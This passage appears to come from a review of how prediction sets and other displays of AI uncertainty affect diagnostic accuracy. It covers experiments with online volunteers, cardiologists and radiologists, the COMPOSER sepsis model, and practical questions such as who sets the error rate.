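The usefulness of a prediction set also depends on the number of possible labels. Cresswell and colleagues used tasks with 10 or 20 labels, and the sets averaged fewer than three. With 1,000 labels, a set can contain 91 and still exclude nine tenths of the possibilities. People who can't identify a blurred photograph may welcome 30 suggestions, but few would want that many for a photograph they recognise.

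Results also depend on whether the model or the person is better at the task. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment with photographs, the model's accuracy varied more between kinds of object than people's did. On objects the model recognised poorly, such as bandages, batteries and blankets, people given prediction sets tended to do worse than people without help. On others, such as backpacks and candles, people with sets sometimes beat both the model and the people without help. An average gain can therefore hide losses on the labels the model recognises poorly. In the same team's later experiment, separate thresholds similarly made the benefit less equal between groups.

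### What photographs can show about diagnosis

The "experts" in the studies by Babbar and colleagues and by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez were online volunteers. A volunteer looking at a blurred photograph has no information that the model lacks. Doctors often have such information, so they might gain more than the volunteers did from being free to reject a set, and lose more if they had to choose from it.

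The volunteers also had to give one answer immediately, and all mistakes counted equally. A doctor can order another test before deciding, so a long set could be useful to her even if it would lower her accuracy in an experiment that asks for a single label.

Some volunteers also had the advantage of feedback. Cresswell and colleagues told participants the right answer after every question, which let them learn how far to trust the sets. The researchers also balanced the labels so that none was rare. In a clinic, a doctor may find out the right answer weeks later or never, and may see too few cases of a rare disease to learn how reliable the model is for it.

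Experiments with photographs are better evidence of how people handle a display than of how much clinicians would gain from it. Searching a long list takes effort, whether it contains animals or diseases, and a wrong suggestion can sway someone who is unsure. Medical training may weaken these effects, particularly for diseases that a doctor sees often, but it is unlikely to remove them. The size of any gain is much less likely to carry over to clinicians, because it varied with the model, the number of labels and the comparison condition even among participants from the same online platform.

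## Studies with clinicians

Few experiments have had doctors make diagnoses with prediction sets. The most direct test, *Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025), involved 62 cardiologists and electrocardiograms (ECGs), where different heart conditions can produce overlapping patterns. One group received a single diagnosis as advice, and the other received a set of possible diagnoses. The study also tested written explanations of the advice.

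Prediction sets improved accuracy, particularly in complex cases (d = 0.53) and among cardiologists with less than ten years' experience (d = 0.67). Case-specific explanations improved it further (d = 0.62). If d compares readers, as in the experiments with volunteers, and each group had 31 people, the 95% interval around 0.53 would run from about 0 to 1, so the true effect could be negligible or very large. The estimate for less experienced cardiologists is even less certain because it comes from fewer people.

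### What the cardiologists saw

The study used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which participants work with what looks like a finished system while the experimenters control its output. This let them decide which ECGs came with wrong advice and how long each set was. Folgado and colleagues' abstract does not give the coverage target, the average set size, the share of sets that contained the true diagnosis, or whether either group saw confidence values.

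How to interpret the result depends on how often each aid included the right diagnosis and whether the single diagnoses came with a confidence value. If the single diagnosis was right for 14 of 20 ECGs and the sets contained the right one for 19, the cardiologists with sets saw the right diagnosis five more times, and a plain list of three might have helped just as much. If the single diagnoses came without a confidence value, the sets were also compared with a weaker aid than most real systems can provide. The study is good evidence that cardiologists can use a list of diagnoses, but weaker evidence for conformal sets in particular.

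The gain in complex cases fits the experiments with volunteers, in which Zhang and colleagues found that sets helped mainly with hard images. The effect of explanations is harder to interpret, because a good explanation may help a doctor check the AI's advice or just persuade her to accept it. In an earlier questionnaire study of 44 cardiology residents and specialists reading ECGs with AI support, Cabitza (2023) found that trust, the perceived quality of explanations and the tendency to leave the decision to the machine were correlated.

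*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* also tested invented AI advice. Primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear infections from 21 images, and the advice was right for 18 and wrong for three. Average accuracy rose from 64% without the advice to 75% with it. Participants were already less accurate on those three images than on the other 18 without advice, and the gap widened with it. The average gain would probably have been smaller if the researchers had made the advice wrong more often.

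### Radiologists with a list, a single answer or an argument

A larger randomised experiment tested lists of diagnoses with no coverage guarantee. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years' experience. Each read the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and typed a diagnosis. One group worked alone. The others saw advice that the language model GPT-4 had written in one of three formats:

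- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a differential diagnosis, which listed the five likeliest conditions in order, with a short reason for each
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning

The researchers left the model's mistakes in. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong.

| Advice | Radiologists | Model right | Gain in accuracy over no advice (95% interval) | Wrong advice followed |
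|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | | |
| Single diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Only the step-by-step reasoning clearly improved accuracy. Accuracy was 9.7 points higher with it than with the list, which was not measurably better than no advice. When the first item on the list was wrong, most radiologists still gave it as their answer.

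The list's first item was right in 13 of the 20 cases and its second in three more. The third, fourth and fifth items were never right, so a list of two would have had the same 80% coverage. The list contained the right diagnosis in three (43%) of the seven cases where the first item was wrong. But radiologists gave that wrong first item as their answer in at least 63% of their readings of those seven cases, so at most 37% of the readings could have been correct.

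Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of diagnoses may narrow what a doctor considers. They cite research showing that people using fault trees, the branching diagrams engineers use to list causes of a breakdown, tend to overlook causes the diagram omits. A list of five diagnoses could likewise look complete. The step-by-step version named only one diagnosis, but readers could check its argument and consider other diagnoses if it was wrong.

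The comparison between formats is partly confounded because GPT-4 gave different answers in each. The first item on the list was right 15 percentage points less often than the diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically, and the reasoning format still did better. They also ran an analysis limited to cases where the advice was equally right or equally wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 95.8% of the time with the list, 94.0% with the reasoning and 77.6% without advice. These percentages appear to come from only eight cases, and with accuracy that high, the advice was almost certainly right in them. So the list did harm only when its first item was wrong.

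Unlike these lists, a conformal set has a known miss rate and is short when the model is confident, but it gives no reasons. The basic version also has no order, so there is no first item to anchor on. Volunteers did anchor on the first of two suggestions from a language model, but no one seems to have tested whether removing the order makes doctors less likely to settle on the wrong label.

The study is limited by its use of a February 2024 version of GPT-4. That version alone did better than every group of radiologists, and newer models may do better still. Spitzer and colleagues think lists may suit more accurate models. The radiologists rated all three formats about equally helpful, so a hospital could not have found the best one by asking them.

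### Does showing uncertainty help clinicians?

Studies of other ways to show a model's uncertainty have mostly measured trust or speed, and have less to report on accuracy.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a study in which nine physicians reviewed a model's outlines of diseased tissue on MRI scans, with and without a display of the model's uncertainty. The display raised their trust in the outlines from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, slightly raised their ratings of the outlines' quality, and cut review time from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. If both versions showed the same outlines, the display improved the physicians' opinion of the model without changing its output. Faster review is useful only if physicians still catch the errors, and these figures do not show whether they did.

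Doctors may also find it hard to judge when to trust a model. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten general physicians in Japan judged whether the system's advice was reliable in each case, while ten others used the system as usual. The first group judged 123 of 200 answers correctly, not far above the 100 expected from guessing. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% in the other group, but with so few physicians the difference could easily be due to chance. The length of a prediction set is supposed to make it easier to judge when to trust a model, but the study did not test sets.

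AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in which ten readers assessed 100 chest cases with a language model's suggestions. Correct decisions were more common when the model was confident, and the researchers thought expertise may protect readers from persuasive but wrong arguments. If so, the less experienced cardiologists who gained most from Folgado and colleagues' sets may also be the most easily misled when a set omits the correct diagnosis.

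Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with pharmacists, reported in *Effect of uncertainty-aware artificial intelligence models on human reaction time and decision-making*, comparing AI that shows its confidence with AI that gives only a prediction. They concluded that systems have to be designed to avoid overreliance.

### From fourteen papers to a few readers

The 14 clinical papers that Vazquez and Facelli found in 2021 covered problems such as the progression of mild memory loss to dementia, stroke risk from ultrasound images of the neck arteries, and survival with breast cancer. Most of the studies lacked clinicians' input and did not compare different approaches or consider what adoption in a clinic would require. The team that studied abdominal pain proposed a table showing doctors which conditions were likely to be confused, but reported no test of it in a clinic.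 The review excluded image analysis, so it undercounts the clinical papers in the field.

Researchers now routinely compare several conformal methods on the same data, and clinicians take part more often, though mostly as advisers or judges. For example, radiologists assessed drafted reports, and doctors set the costs for Li and Yu. None of these clinicians had to diagnose a patient with a prediction set on the screen, as Folgado and colleagues' cardiologists did.

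There appears to be no published randomised trial in which doctors used conformal sets to care for patients, and no experiment comparing the sets with calibrated probabilities among dermatologists, pathologists or general physicians. The only interviews about how clinicians read the sets seem to be the four from which Lu and colleagues identified the rule-in and rule-out uses. These gaps matter because, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* argues, a set does not determine how it is best used. Two doctors could read the same set in opposite ways, and nobody has measured which reading is more common.

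The registered trial closest to a study of prediction sets is *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, at the University of California, San Francisco. Clinicians read written cases and see AI output, some of it deliberately misleading. The output appears either as a standard probability or as an update of the clinician's own estimate, with or without 95% intervals. The trial does not include prediction sets, but clinicians state a probability for each diagnosis and choose tests and treatments. A trial of prediction sets could use the same outcomes, because a long set might lower a doctor's accuracy on a single answer and still lead her to order the right test.

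### A conformal method in two emergency departments

Conformal prediction has also reached patients in a form that doesn't show staff prediction sets. COMPOSER is a neural network that uses hospital records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before it becomes obvious. Its developers' paper, *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, reports that such systems raise too many false alarms, work poorly in new hospitals and lead staff to rely on them too much. COMPOSER therefore uses conformal prediction to check whether a patient resembles the cases it learned from. If not, it marks the case "indeterminate" instead of raising an alarm, which makes it closer to an abstaining model than to one that lists possible diagnoses.

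In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied the model's introduction at two emergency departments in San Diego. They compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from before the introduction with 1,152 from the five months after it. The system sent nurses about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed 5.9% of the alerts without responding, and in more than half they said they would notify a doctor immediately. Boussina and colleagues attribute an earlier reported 75% cut in false alarms to the model's "indeterminate" category.

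After the system started, the in-hospital death rate among patients with sepsis fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points with a standard error of about 1 point. Boussina and colleagues estimated a larger reduction of 1.9 points by comparing the 9.5% with a statistical forecast of 11.4%, which allowed for trends, seasons and the mix of patients. The evidence that the system saved lives therefore depends on the forecast that the death rate would otherwise have risen. The fall was significant at only one of the two hospitals, there was no comparison group from the same months, and the researchers did not measure harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

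Even if the benefit is real, the study compared the whole system with no system, so it does not show how much the conformal part contributed. It also provides no evidence about prediction sets.

### What clinicians' screens show now

Gray, Page and colleagues (2024), in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 130 tools that were in clinical use, had been tested in clinical practice or were publicly available. Ninety expressed some uncertainty, and 68 of these gave a bare probability, such as "risk of X = 70%". A few added confidence intervals, and some used phrases such as "10 out of 100". None of the outputs the review describes is a prediction set. Only one tool's developers had tested how an "unsure" answer affected the results.

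Gray and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that these probabilities are clear. One tool for sleep apnoea, in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep, gives a figure such as 31%. This could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, or that the patient has it on 31% of nights. Prediction sets avoid this confusion, but their coverage figure can be misread in a different way, as described earlier.

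The review covers papers published up to March 2024, so it would miss newer products and those whose makers publish nothing. No published account seems to describe a product in routine use that shows doctors conformal sets of diagnoses. One obstacle is access to the model's scores. *Uncertainty quantification of U‐Net based segmentation tool using conformal prediction* describes a method for software that outlines organs on scans. The method needs softmax outputs, so it cannot be applied directly to commercial systems. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system that outputs only a final label has the same problem, unless the vendor supplies the scores or builds the sets itself.

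### Reading time and repeated warnings

In interviews reported in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, several clinicians asked for an indication of how certain the system is, and one doctor wanted "shades of confidence". Several also wanted to take in the information at a glance, with little text.

These wishes conflict with the formats that have helped. Spitzer and colleagues' step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, their lists 209, and their single diagnoses 63. At 250 words a minute, a list takes about 50 seconds to read and a single diagnosis about 15, so a radiologist who reads 50 cases a day would spend about half an hour more on the lists. A bare set of two or three labels takes a few seconds to read, but it gives the clinician no explanation to check.

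A hospital could save time by showing sets only when they contain more than one label, but doctors would then get no warning about one-label sets, which can be wrong more often than the coverage target suggests. Showing a long set for most patients risks alert fatigue, as the "atypical" label did in the Parkinson's study. COMPOSER's low alert rate suggests that staff will respond to warnings if there are few of them, though a sepsis alert also calls for a specific action, which a list of diagnoses does not.

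Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. In the design by Noorani and colleagues, the doctor writes her own list before seeing the set, which protects her independent judgement. Seeing the set earlier might help her think of more diagnoses but also anchor her on the wrong ones, and only a trial that varies the timing could show which effect is larger.

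### Who chooses the error rate

Researchers differ on who should set α. Hulsman and colleagues leave it to the end users of their lung nodule detector, who can trade missed nodules against false positives. This is reasonable if a department chooses one setting and keeps it, but it fails if each doctor adjusts the setting for each patient after seeing the result.

A doctor who sees five diagnoses at 95% coverage may find the list too long and lower the setting to 90%, then 80%, until one diagnosis remains. If she does this for every patient, she always ends up with the model's top diagnosis, and her actual coverage is the model's accuracy, perhaps 70%, whatever percentage the screen shows. The coverage guarantee holds only if she chooses the level before she sees the set.

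Different uses need different settings, since ruling out a bleed requires much higher coverage than suggesting diagnoses for a puzzling rash. The available data also limit the choice. Li and Yu could not reach their clinical target of 1% severe errors with the severe cases they had, so a hospital may have to choose between an error limit that doctors accept and one it can verify. Kladny and colleagues worry that the usual guarantee may encourage inexperienced clinicians to calibrate on too few cases. A department that chooses α therefore probably needs a statistician to work out how many cases that choice requires.

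### Explaining a miss

A clinic that sees 50 patients a day and uses prediction sets with 95% coverage should expect two or three sets a day to omit the correct diagnosis. In most of these cases the doctor may notice the mistake or find it with a later test. If she doesn't, the patient may ask why the system left out the disease.

A prediction set omits a disease because its score was worse than a threshold computed from earlier patients, which is not a medical reason. A doctor who considered the disease and rejected it on examination can explain her own reasoning, but one who stopped looking because the list seemed complete has little to add. An on-screen note such as "about 1 in 20 of these lists omits the correct diagnosis" might make doctors less likely to stop looking too soon, though no one seems to have tested such wording with them.

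A single miss at 95% coverage does not indicate a fault. To detect a real fault, the hospital has to monitor coverage, which requires storing each set along with the α, threshold and model version that produced it.
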